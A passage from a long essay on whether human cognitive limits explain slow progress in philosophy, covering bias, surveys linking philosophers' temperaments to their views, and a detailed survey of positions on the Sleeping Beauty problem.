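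In a 2005 University of Queensland news release, Halford also warned that overloaded industrial workers may switch to a simplified version of a task that leaves something out. A worker may discover the mistake when the machinery stops, but a philosopher who simplifies a problem in this way may publish the result without noticing what is missing.

### What writing, colleagues and machines can do

These experiments measured what people can take in at once, which is less than they can work out with pencil and paper over a year. Boudry and colleagues object that pessimists always discuss the brain without its tools. People can write down what they would otherwise forget, and scientists use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. The scientific community as a whole understands everything behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single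 scientist does.

Since people can keep combining such aids and inventing new ones, Boudry and colleagues expect each step of inquiry to take more effort than the last, but no step to be impossible. They challenge pessimists to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to a solution.

McGinn would have to meet that challenge, but most people who blame slow progress on cognitive limits would not. Limits that make the answers hard but not impossible to reach are enough to explain it, and a more capable species might reach those answers much faster.

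The aids work extremely well for long arguments, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows. Philosophers can also write out their premises and have a computer check the inference. But someone then has to judge the premises, and that work is harder to divide among specialists than it is in physics. A physicist can usually rely on a colleague's measurement without repeating it, while a philosopher of mind who needs a theory of causation has to choose among several, each with able defenders.

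The choices also affect each other. A view of free will can seem more or less plausible depending on one's views about causation, responsibility and the self, much as the preference for fresh cake depended on flavor and icing. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of answers. A computer can list them and remove the inconsistent ones, but someone still has to compare the rest, and philosophers have no agreed way of breaking that comparison into small steps.

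Limited memory might also limit the concepts people can form. *Draft/WIP*, a forum post about intellectual progress, suggests that people can create a new concept only if they can hold its component ideas in mind together, and that whiteboards help only up to a point. If so, some ideas are impossible for people to invent. The history of mathematics gives some reason to doubt this, because mathematicians build concepts in layers and can treat each finished layer as one item in the next.

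### Following an argument but misjudging it

A philosopher can state an opponent's argument so well that the opponent has nothing to add, and still give it too little weight. This bias needs different remedies from forgetfulness, because biased errors accumulate differently from random ones.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 25 considerations, and a philosopher misjudges the weight of each by about one unit, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically about √25 = 5 units. If the philosopher instead misjudges each weight by only half a unit, but always in the same direction, the total error is 12.5 units. Averaging the opinions of many philosophers reduces the random errors but not a bias they all share.

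Colleagues are useful when an argument is too big for one person, but they may be no help against bias if they had the same teachers. If they lean in different directions, they can correct one another, but only if each is willing to give way. More intelligence also may not help, since a clever person may just be better at finding reasons for a favorite view. A more capable species would need better judgement as well as a larger memory.

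### Walker's plan for better philosophers

If philosophy is too hard for philosophers, we can either give it more modest aims, as many twentieth-century thinkers wanted, or create better philosophers. Walker proposes creating beings as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes. He considers genetic engineering, computers and selective breeding as ways to create them.

One of Walker's examples is a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimeters, compared with about 1,300 for a human and 400 for a great ape of human size. He hypothesizes that it would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. Its brain would be 900 cubic centimeters larger than ours, the same difference as between ours and the ape's. But our brain is more than three times the size of the ape's, while the new one would be only 1.7 times the size of ours. Repeating the ratio would take more than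 4,000 cubic centimeters. Walker admits that nobody has a scale for comparing the intelligence of species and that a brain's organization may matter more than its size. The figure of 2,200 is therefore little more than a guess, though his proposal doesn't depend on it.

Walker wants such beings because of a kind of doubt that he thinks philosophers have neglected. This is *noetic* skepticism, or doubt about whether we can even form the true hypothesis. *Justificatory* skepticism, by contrast, is doubt about whether we can justify what we believe. Someone might accept the big bang theory, for example, but wonder whether a demon planted the evidence. Walker illustrates noetic skepticism by imagining that the true theory of the universe requires 10<sup>54</sup> separate initial conditions, each of which takes at least that many bits to describe. Nobody could consider this theory in detail, let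 alone wrongly reject it. The obstacle in his example is complexity, but noetic skepticism also covers theories that require concepts people lack.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of thoughts beyond our concepts makes no sense. On his view, two groups could have different conceptual schemes only if their languages couldn't be translated into each other. He thought this was impossible, because being translatable is part of what makes something a language. Walker answers that translation might fail in only one direction. An adult can put anything a five-year-old says into adult language, but the child can't translate everything the adult says. Superior beings might stand in the same relation to us. Davidson mentioned such asymmetries but set them aside. They matter because these beings could prove that they had a language by speaking ours fluently.

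Walker adds a second reply in case Davidson is right about all languages. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and these calls carry information although they fall far short of language. Walker suggests that superior beings might use a "hyperlanguage" that surpasses our languages as ours surpass the calls. This shows at most that Davidson hasn't ruled out the possibility, and Walker doesn't claim to have refuted him.

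Morton also compares adults with five-year-olds, who can't think about death or the immensity of space as adults do. A child can still tell that adults understand things she doesn't, and adults can tell the same about a brilliant mathematician. People can therefore recognize that someone is thinking without knowing what the thought is, which is another point against Davidson. An ant doesn't recognize us as thinking creatures at all. Morton leaves open whether we would be more like the child or the ant if we met a more intelligent species. He also conjectures that beings who could solve more problems would notice more distinctions, and so might be just as puzzled as we are, but by puzzles we don't notice.

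The comparison with a five-year-old may be too encouraging. She lacks learning and a little working memory, and in fifteen years she will understand most of what adults say. A dog is a better model of cognitive closure, because it sees us as fellow social creatures but will never learn what we think about prime numbers, however much time it has.

### A puzzle that takes four sentences

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they make her forget that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

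Beauty has only three possible situations (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday), which is within even the lowest estimates of working memory capacity, so specialists can't be disagreeing because they lose track of the story. They might still lose track of the argument about it, because a short question can need a very long answer, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. Specialists test each answer to the puzzle against other cases and against general rules for belief, and it may be that nobody can weigh all of that together. But tools should ease this limit, since specialists can write the material down and much of it is mathematical.

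A missing concept is harder to rule out. Everyone understands coins, waking up and probability, but this doesn't show that people have every concept they need, because McGinn's imaginary beings could also state their question in familiar words. Beauty's uncertainty is partly about what day it is, so it involves self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like). People may not yet have the right concept of evidence for such beliefs, though they may be slow to form it rather than unable to.

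Bias could distort people's reasoning about a puzzle of any length. Few people have a religious or political reason to care about Beauty's coin, so ordinary wishful thinking is unlikely. But a specialist who learned one theory of probability as a student, or who has defended an answer in print, has something to lose by changing sides.

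## If arguments do not settle philosophical opinion, what does?

A specialist who would lose something by changing sides can usually keep the old view without making an obvious mistake. Chalmers observes that nearly every philosophical argument for a strong conclusion has a *deniable premise*, one that an informed opponent can reject without giving up much. A mathematician who rejected an axiom of arithmetic, or a chemist who rejected a result that many laboratories had reproduced, would have to give up far more.

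### How to avoid a conclusion

A well-known argument about consciousness concerns zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. The argument goes:

1. People can coherently conceive of zombies.
2. If people can coherently conceive of zombies, then zombies are possible.
3. So zombies are possible.

Physicalists have to reject the conclusion, because they think the physical facts about a being determine whether it is conscious. They can't fault the logic, so they deny a premise. Some deny premise 1 and say that anyone who thought hard enough about zombies would find a contradiction in the idea. Others deny premise 2. They point out that people can imagine discovering that water is not H<sub>2</sub>O, but it doesn't follow that water could have been something else.

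In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 16% called zombies inconceivable, 36% conceivable but impossible, and 23% possible. So about half rejected the conclusion, but they disagreed about what was wrong with the argument. Chalmers says that philosophers, himself included, sometimes reject a conclusion first, see which premises they would have to deny, and then deny them. The survey doesn't show that anyone did this, since some people may have doubted premise 2 before they had any opinion about physicalism.

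Rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems false can be reasonable. Anyone who sees a neat proof that 1 = 2 should look for the mistake. But logic doesn't determine when to do this. Suppose a physicalist thinks premise 1 is 90% likely to be true and premise 2 is 80% likely. By the rules of probability, the conclusion must then be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 70% likely. If the physicalist had thought it only 10% likely, they could restore consistency by raising the conclusion to 70%, lowering premise 2 to 20%, or lowering both premises to 55%. The choice depends on which claims seemed most secure to begin with, which the argument doesn't settle.

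Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the field thinks succeed. Most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views, and such arguments rarely rule out a broad position like physicalism. According to John Rawls, his Harvard colleague Burton Dreben was more pessimistic, and thought that philosophers ultimately appeal to different "data" and that no argument can resolve this difference.

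Arguments do change some minds. Chalmers has the impression that he has persuaded more people that a notebook can be part of someone's mind than that physicalism is false. Few people had a firm opinion about the notebook question beforehand. So an argument can persuade undecided people even if they could deny one of its premises. The puzzle is mainly why philosophers are so attached to their answers to the big questions.

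### What people fall back on

According to the limits claim, premises are deniable mainly because people can't weigh the whole case correctly. They could withhold judgement, but few philosophers do. In a 2009 survey, only about 16% sided with neither physicalism nor non-physicalism, and some of those had another view or objected to the question.

Anyone who attributes slow progress to cognitive limits therefore has to explain how people form opinions that the arguments don't settle. The simplest suggestion is that they go by how plausible a premise feels. One person finds it obvious that zombies are possible, another finds the idea silly, and neither can say much more about it. If temperament or past experience affects these feelings, it will also affect people's philosophical opinions.

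People also adopt opinions from their teachers and colleagues. This is sensible when the teachers know the answer, but it can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If 30 philosophers accept a view and 27 of them adopted it from the other three, their agreement is little more evidence for the view than the agreement of three people.

Finally, a career in philosophy can reward some opinions more than others. A graduate student needs a supervisor who finds the thesis promising, and an established philosopher may have built a reputation on one position. These rewards may affect which objections philosophers spend months trying to answer, and they may then sincerely conclude that the objections to their own side have better answers.

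In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins gives rivalry a larger role. On Collins's account, philosophers compete for limited attention, and they get it by disagreeing with someone prominent. But an audience can follow only a few positions at once, so Collins expects roughly three to six schools to survive in any period. If there are more, the weaker ones merge or fail to attract students. If one school dominates, its members start to disagree among themselves.

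Collins's explanation is as much an alternative to the limits claim as support for it. If he is right, much cleverer philosophers might also split into a handful of schools, as long as they still wanted attention and got it by disagreeing. Scientists compete for attention too, but Collins thinks their instruments keep giving them new things to discover, which philosophers lack, so scientists gain more by moving on than by reopening old disputes.

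### Temperament

The idea that philosophers' personalities shape their doctrines is much older than any survey. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote in 1886 that every great philosophy so far had been its author's confession, a kind of unconscious autobiography. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the psychologist and philosopher William James claimed that temperament biases philosophers more strongly than any of their objective premises. He said they never mention it because nobody accepts it as a reason. James distinguished "tender-minded" philosophers, who tend to be optimistic, religious, and drawn to principles and free will, from "tough-minded" ones, who tend to be pessimistic, irreligious, and drawn to facts and fatalism.

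In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), the psychologist David Yaden and the philosopher Derek Anderson tested this idea on professional philosophers. They emailed 3,683 people, mostly at leading philosophy departments, and also advertised the survey online. They kept complete answers from 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors. The participants answered the thirty questions from the 2009 survey, then others about their personality, mood, politics, habits and experiences.

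Most of the predictions that Yaden and Anderson registered in advance failed. They combined six views, including theism, non-physicalism and belief in an undetermined free will, into an "anti-naturalism" score meant to capture part of James's tender-minded type. The score had no detectable relation to agreeableness, conscientiousness or happiness, or to performance on a short test of whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. People with higher scores tended to be less interested in numerical information, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.14, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

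They also searched for other relations between traits and the 70 possible answers. Since so many comparisons would produce some false alarms, they multiplied each p-value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance) by 70. These are some of the correlations that remained significant:

| Trait or experience | Philosophical view | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Life-changing religious experience | Theism | 0.63 |
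| Life-changing religious experience | Physicalism | −0.45 |
| Right-leaning politics | Theism | 0.32 |
| Right-leaning politics | Free will exists and is incompatible with determinism | 0.30 |
| Marijuana use | Laws of nature are only regularities | 0.27 |
| Satisfaction with life | There is no free will | −0.24 |
| Interest in numerical information | Consequentialism | 0.22 |
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | There is no free will | 0.21 |
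| Psychedelic use | Moral realism | −0.21 |
| Interest in numerical information | Physicalism | 0.20 |

Most of these correlations are modest. If half of all philosophers were interested in numbers and half were physicalists, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of those with the interest were physicalists, compared with 40% of the others. The strongest correlation, between religious experience and theism, is the least surprising, because a theist is more likely to describe an experience as religious.

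Yaden and Anderson conclude that James went too far, which seems right about any single trait they measured. Their failure to find an effect of personality is weaker evidence, because they measured each of five personality traits with only two questions, and with 314 people a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to pass their strict test. A real correlation of 0.15 would have passed only about a quarter of the time. Small effects can also add up. Twenty unrelated traits, each correlated at 0.15 with some view, would together account for 20 × 0.15<sup>2</sup> = 45% of the variation in it. Nobody has found twenty such traits, but the study doesn't rule them out.

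### Age, gender and country

Small effects are easier to detect in the 2020 survey, which had more than five times as many respondents. Younger philosophers were more likely to think that eating animals and animal products is wrong (r = 0.27) and that time travel is metaphysically possible (0.18). Women were less favorable to capitalism than other respondents (−0.19) and somewhat more likely to be idealists about the external world (0.15). Yaden and Anderson found no significant correlations with age or gender, but their test would tend to miss effects of this size.

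Some of the differences correspond to where philosophers trained. Those with British doctorates were more likely to say that nobody can analyze knowledge into simpler parts (0.20). The best-known defender of that view, Timothy Williamson, taught at Oxford. American philosophers were more likely than others to believe in God (0.15), and Americans in general are more religious than people in most other rich countries.

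These are among the largest correlations the pollsters calculated, so the typical effect of background must be smaller. Another philosophical opinion usually predicts a philosopher's view much better. Theism, for instance, had a correlation of −0.52 with physicalism and 0.45 with the belief that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. James would have expected these views to go together, but there is also a logical explanation, since anyone who believes in an immaterial God already accepts that a mind need not be physical.

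The 2020 survey gives little support to the idea that philosophers divide into two types by temperament. If they did, a few underlying dimensions should predict most of their answers, but the two broadest patterns accounted for about 12% and 9% of the variation. Many smaller influences that differ from question to question could still shape philosophers' opinions.

### Oxford, Harvard and Quine

A survey may miss the influence of a particular teacher on a particular question. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes an example in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961, Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate work. Philosophers at Oxford made great use of the distinction between *analytic* truths, true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and *synthetic* truths, which depend on more than that. At Harvard, Quine had argued that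 the distinction was a mistake.

At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether any given claim was analytic or synthetic. In the second year, Cohen read "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", Quine's attack on the distinction, and did not want it to be right, but tried hard not to let that affect the verdict. After studying Quine's arguments and several replies, Cohen decided that Quine's arguments were not good. But most people of the same generation who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen could not believe that this was a coincidence.

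Cohen's explanation is that students at each university were especially impressed by the local reasons because personal contact made them more persuasive. Cohen read both sides and reached a verdict by reasoning rather than simple imitation, and presumably many students at Harvard did the same. If the explanation is correct, a teacher's influence acts partly by changing how strong an argument seems, so people can't detect it just by checking whether they have reasons for their view. However, Cohen relied on memory and did not count anyone's opinions.

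Chalmers gives a similar account of the profession as a whole. The distinction was unpopular for decades after Quine's article, and Chalmers thinks this had something to do with Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students. By 2009, nine years after Quine's death, 65% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the distinction and 27% rejected or leaned against it. We would expect such a recovery if Quine's standing had helped keep the distinction unpopular. But philosophers also had half a century to find better replies to Quine, and nobody polled them in the 1960s to find out how unpopular the distinction was.

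### Did the cause come first?

Alternatively, people may choose their surroundings because of what they already believe. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favored theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying arguments for God may have converted some of the specialists, but many were probably believers who chose the subject because they cared about it. Similarly, a student who found Quine's article convincing might have applied to Harvard to work with him, in which case the link between university and opinion would be partly the result of an argument.

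Cohen's own choice doesn't fit this explanation. He had no opinion about whether the philosophers at Oxford were better than Quine, and chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. This is good evidence about only one student, and others may have chosen for more philosophical reasons.

Selection also affects who becomes a philosopher. *Thinking Differently* (McKee, Boulhadi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with 1,254 participants, compared people trained in philosophy with the general population on traits such as autism, ADHD and the inability to form mental images. Statistical models that used only these traits performed better than models that used only people's answers to philosophical thought experiments, which suggests that the traits may better indicate who is drawn to philosophy or good at it. When philosophers agree, it might therefore be partly because philosophy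 attracts certain kinds of minds.

Even if a trait came before an opinion, something else might explain the link between them. Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* reports two studies, with 1,299 people in total, in which people who did better on tests of reflection were more likely to hold certain philosophical opinions, such as preferring atheism to theism. Most of these correlations were no longer detectable once the analysis accounted for other differences between people.

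Philosophical beliefs can also influence psychological traits. Yaden and Anderson point out that believing there is no free will might make people depressed, rather than depression leading them to that belief. And some traits may give people different evidence. Someone who has had an overwhelming experience of God's presence has something to explain that other people don't. Similarly, earlier studies linked cognitive scientists' opinions about the role of mental images in thought to the vividness of their own images. If these scientists were generalizing from their own minds, they may have needed to compare their experiences more than they needed greater intelligence.

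### Scientists have temperaments too

Chalmers points out that scientists also have teachers, ambitions and powerful colleagues, yet they converge. It is hard to believe that social pressure alone explains why people finished the human genome project but have not solved the mind–body problem.

Such influences can operate in a science such as psychology. In *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) asked 7,973 researchers for their positions on 16 disputed themes, such as whether personality is stable throughout life, and measured their cognitive traits. Researchers who were more comfortable with ambiguity, for instance, were less inclined to see human behavior as rational and self-interested, though the link was modest (a regression coefficient of −0.18). Traits were also detectably linked to what the researchers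 had published.

The study has the same weakness as the surveys of philosophers: graduate students usually choose their laboratories, as Sulik and colleagues note. Only about 3% of those invited took part, according to PsyPost. Still, the study makes it less likely that philosophers are unusual in letting temperament affect their work. Most of the psychologists did agree on some themes, such as the need to study behavior in its social setting.

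One reasonable reading of these findings is that temperament and teachers influence opinion in every field, but more so where the evidence is less decisive. Chalmers similarly suggests that social resistance to an idea may take hold more easily when the idea is far from any data. A chemist can answer a stubborn supervisor by repeating the experiment, but a philosopher can only offer another argument with a premise the supervisor can deny.

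This answers the objection, but it means temperament and teachers can't be the basic explanation for slow progress, because something else must first make philosophical arguments indecisive. Human limits could do that, but so could a lack of facts for the arguments to establish, or evidence that leaves the question open even for a perfect reasoner. A correlation between temperament and opinion is consistent with all three explanations, so it supports step 3 of the limits claim much better than step 2.

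### A study that could separate influence from selection

Yaden and Anderson call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. A study could ask applicants for their opinions before graduate school and again five years later. Waiting lists would help, because whether the next person on a list gets a place often depends on whether someone else turns one down. Suppose half of the applicants near the cut-off accept the analytic/synthetic distinction when they apply. If 75% of those who get in accept it five years later, compared with 50% of those who just missed out and studied elsewhere, the department probably caused the difference. Selection couldn't easily explain the gap, since both groups had wanted to go there.

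The main obstacle is the number of students. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 people in each group, and most philosophy departments admit only a few graduate students a year. Large undergraduate courses would be more practical. A university could randomly assign students to discussion groups whose teachers hold opposite views, and compare the students' opinions at the end.

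This would show that teachers influence opinion, but not how. Researchers could then give every student the same arguments but vary which side a famous philosopher is said to support. If students tended to adopt that side, the cause would be the philosopher's standing, since the arguments were the same. Sleeping Beauty would suit this experiment because it is quick to explain and few students already have an opinion about it.

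To test the limits claim, researchers could repeat the experiment with a probability puzzle that has a known proof, and give the proof to half of the students. If people rely on famous names because they can't assess the arguments, the name should matter much less to students who have followed the proof. If it mattered just as much to them, difficulty would be a poor explanation of why people defer.

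## What do people disagree about in the Sleeping Beauty problem?

Beauty knows from Sunday that researchers will wake her only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with a drug in between to make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. People disagree about what her credence in heads (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should be at that point. Thirders say 1/3, and halfers say 1/2. Each side has a short argument that looks like a proof, but nobody has found a proof that everyone accepts.

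The problem grew out of examples by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines a huge hotel with a drugged sleeper in every room. In the hard version of a game, the organizers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. In the easy version, they wake everybody. A sleeper who wakes without knowing which version was played should conclude that it was almost certainly the easy one. Halfers can agree, because a sleeper in the hard version would probably never have woken. Beauty's case is more difficult because she was certain to wake however the coin landed.

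Robert Stalnaker, who knew of similar examples from Zuboff's unpublished work, named the problem. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version in 1997 and gave reasons for two answers without choosing between them. Philosophers took it up after Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) argued for 1/3 and David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. By 2017 there were about 100 articles on it, according to the mathematician Peter Winkler's *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*.

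### Elga's two steps

Elga argues in two steps that Beauty, on waking, should find her three possible situations (heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday) equally likely.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. It would then be either Monday or Tuesday, and the two wakings feel exactly the same, so she should give each day a credence of 1/2. Tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday must therefore have been equally likely before she learned this.
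2. Suppose instead that she learned it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could wait and toss the coin on Monday night, which shouldn't affect her answer. She would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday must therefore have been equally likely too.

If all three are equally likely, each has a credence of 1/3, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

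Both steps rely on *conditionalization*, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. Beauty rules out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up her credences in the rest proportionally so that they add up to 1.

Elga admits it is strange that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing new about what the world is like. He explains that the day has become relevant. On waking, she thinks heads has a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and she is 2/3 confident that it is Monday, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

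Halfers ask why Beauty should not adopt a credence of 1/3 in heads on Sunday, if she can already foresee that she will rationally have it when she wakes. Winkler answers with the case of a man whose town sounds a siren at exactly 7:00 if snow has closed the schools. He wakes early, has no clock, and thinks a closure is 50% likely. As he lies there in silence, his credence drops, because it may already be past seven. He can predict that it will be lower at 6:59, perhaps 1/3, but this gives him no reason to lower it now. The example shows that people can rationally foresee such a change, but the man has the silence as evidence, and it is less obvious what evidence Beauty has.

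### Lewis's reply

Lewis starts from Sunday, when everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. She already knows that she will wake up during the experiment. Lewis argues that when she does, she learns nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

The principle behind this, which Hawley (2010) calls "inertia" in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, is very plausible. If your mind is working properly and you neither gain nor lose relevant evidence, you should stay as confident as you were. By Monday morning, nobody has interfered with Beauty's memory.

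Lewis accepts Elga's first step, so he divides the other half equally between the two tails wakings. Heads-Monday gets 1/2, tails-Monday 1/4 and tails-Tuesday 1/4. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, she rules out tails-Tuesday. The remaining credences are 1/2 and 1/4, which scale up to 2/3 and 1/3. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if the researchers won't toss it until that night.

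Most people find this hard to believe, but Lewis accepted it. He thought that known chances fix a person's credences only if the person has no special information about the future, such as a time traveler's report. He thought Beauty has such information because she has learned that she is not yet in the future.

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, uses this reply against Lewis. If "it is Monday, not Tuesday" can be evidence about the coin, then "it is Monday or Tuesday, no longer Sunday", which Beauty learns by waking up, might be evidence too. Lewis gives no reason for counting only the first as evidence. The objection means that Lewis has assumed what thirders deny, though it doesn't show that 1/2 is wrong.

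### Why not 1/2 both times?

Double halfers, including Bostrom, say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and remain 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. This fits both of the intuitions that make the problem hard, but it conflicts with conditionalization, at least in its usual form. Ruling out tails-Tuesday and scaling up the remaining credences would raise heads to 2/3, so a double halfer has to say that Beauty should not update this way.

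Bostrom argues that this only looks like a violation of the rule. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also enters a stage of her life in which she knows what day it is. A moment earlier she was certain that she was not in that stage, so she had no conditional credence in heads given that she was in it, and the rule does not apply. One objection is that anyone who learns something goes from not knowing it to knowing it. Bostrom replies that this change is usually irrelevant but matters in Beauty's case.

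One of Winkler's examples shows why many people are unwilling to make this exception. Half of those who take a new sleeping pill sleep through the night. The other half wake once in the night, go back to sleep and remember nothing about it in the morning. Charlie takes the pill, wakes up behind blackout shades and wonders whether it has worked. If it is still night, it has failed. These are the credences that each view gives him:

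| View | Before he raises the shades | If he sees the sun | If it is dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

On the double halfer's view, seeing the sun can't make Charlie any more confident that the pill has worked, but not seeing it would make him certain that it hasn't. He gives seeing the sun a probability of 3/4, so his average credence after looking will be 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is less than the 1/2 he has now. On the other two views, his average credence after looking equals his current credence.

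Double halfers who update only on facts about what the world is like, and ignore facts about where they are in it, face a related problem. Suppose the researchers repaint the bedroom every night in a color chosen at random from 100, and Beauty opens her eyes and sees red. She learns that she wakes in a red room at least once. This has a probability of 1% if the coin landed heads and 1.99% if it landed tails, so her credence in heads falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0199), or about 0.334. Any other color would have had the same effect. *A challenge for halfers* calls it "absurdly irrational" to keep a credence of 1/2 while knowing that opening one's eyes will justify lowering it. Lewis's halfer avoids this problem by asking how likely it is that the room is red *today*, which is 1% in all three possible awakenings.

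### Four claims that cannot all be true

The positions differ in which of these claims they reject:

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| When Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2. | Thirders |
| After she learns that it is Monday, it should be 1/2. | Lewis's halfers |
| She should respond to learning the day by conditionalization. | Double halfers |
| When she wakes, she should think it might be Tuesday. | Hawley |

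The claims conflict because she can be awake on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. Any credence she gives to Tuesday is therefore part of her credence in tails. Ruling out Tuesday must then raise her credence in heads, to above 1/2 if it started there.

Thirders and Lewis's halfers disagree about whether Beauty should keep her Sunday credence when she wakes. Because they agree that she should then update by conditionalization, they must also disagree about what her credence should be once she learns that it is Monday. Thirders and double halfers agree about that later credence but disagree about whether she reaches it by conditionalization. The two kinds of halfer agree about what her credence should be until she learns what day it is.

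Hawley keeps the first three claims by holding that Beauty should be certain it is Monday whenever she wakes. She would be right on Monday, which is the only day she wakes if the coin lands heads. But if it lands tails, she would also wake on Tuesday, certain of something false. She knows this in advance, so it is hard to see how she could rationally bet everything she owns that it is Monday.

### Counting wakings and placing bets

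If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, the coin would land heads in about 500 runs, with one waking each, and tails in the other 500, with two wakings each. About 500 of the 1,500 wakings, or a third, would therefore be in heads runs. Thirders often think this settles the question. Halfers reply that the coin still lands heads in half of all runs, and that asking Beauty about it twice doesn't make tails more likely.

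The two sides disagree about whether Beauty's credence in heads should match the share of wakings or the share of experiments in which the coin lands heads, and neither has miscounted. Winkler thinks the halfer's reply is somewhat less convincing if someone asks Beauty how likely it is to be Tuesday, because counting wakings then seems more natural.

Bostrom's answer depends on the number of runs. For a single run, he keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2, and for two runs he gets 5/12. If she knows that she will go through thousands of runs and can't tell which one she is in, he agrees that it should be about 1/3, because wakings after heads and wakings after tails will both happen, in known proportions. His view has the awkward consequence that Beauty's credence about today's coin depends on how many other times the researchers toss a coin. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*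 also describes a method whose answer moves from 1/2 toward 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

Bets lead to the same disagreement. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, which Beauty can buy for *p* dollars.

- If she buys one every time she wakes, she gains 1 − *p* once after heads and loses *p* twice after tails. She breaks even if 1 − *p* = 2*p*, so the fair price is 1/3.
- If only one purchase counts in each experiment, she gains 1 − *p* after heads and loses *p* after tails. She breaks even if 1 − *p* = *p*, so the fair price is 1/2.

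Each side can also construct a set of bets that makes an opponent lose money however the coin lands. Suppose a halfer accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At every waking she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet looks fair to her, but she loses $5 overall either way. After heads she has lost $15 and won $10, and after tails she has won $15 and lost $20 over two wakings.

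*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) constructs a pair of bets that thirders would accept despite a guaranteed loss. On Sunday Beauty accepts a deal that pays her $8 on heads and costs her $7 on tails. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer a second deal that costs her $9 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. The second deal counts only once, and after tails it counts only if she accepts it on both days. If she gives heads a credence of 1/3 and is confident that she will make the same choice at both wakings, the second deal has an expected value of $1 for her. Yet the two deals together cost her $1 whichever way the coin lands.

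These results are weak evidence of what Beauty should believe. Whoever designs a bet decides how many times it counts, and can pick whichever number disadvantages the other side. If Beauty knew all the bets beforehand, she could work out on Sunday which to accept, whatever her credence would be on waking.

### A million wakings

Bostrom tests both standard answers with a case in which, if the coin lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty on Monday and on a million further days, and make her forget each waking. By Elga's reasoning, all 1,000,002 possible wakings are equally likely and only one follows heads, so when Beauty wakes she should be 99.9999% sure of tails.

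Lewis's halfer still has a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes, but she divides the other half among 1,000,001 tails wakings, so almost none of it goes to Monday. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads must rise to 1,000,001/1,000,002. She is then almost certain of heads, even though the coin is fair and the researchers may not have tossed it yet.

Bostrom finds both results implausible but thinks the thirder's is easier to defend. He objects that the thirder seems far too confident about a fair coin that is still to be tossed, but she is also almost certain that it isn't Monday, and so that the toss is already over. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads goes back to 1/2. Lewis's halfer has no similar defense, because she knows it is Monday when she becomes so sure of heads.

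A bet makes her position look worse. Suppose the researchers will toss the coin ten times. If it lands heads every time, Beauty will wake only on Monday, and otherwise she will wake on a million days. On Monday they tell her what day it is and offer her a bet that wins her $1,000 if all ten tosses land heads and loses her $100,000 if they don't. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. Yet Lewis's reasoning makes her about 99.8% confident of ten heads, so she should value this terrible bet at about $798.

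### Reasoning from one's own existence

Thirders face a problem when the extra wakings belong to other people. In another of Bostrom's cases, the researchers wake Beauty only on Monday, but if the coin lands tails, they create a duplicate who wakes on Tuesday with the same apparent memories. Beauty can't tell whether she is the original. Elga's two steps still seem to work and give heads a credence of 1/3.

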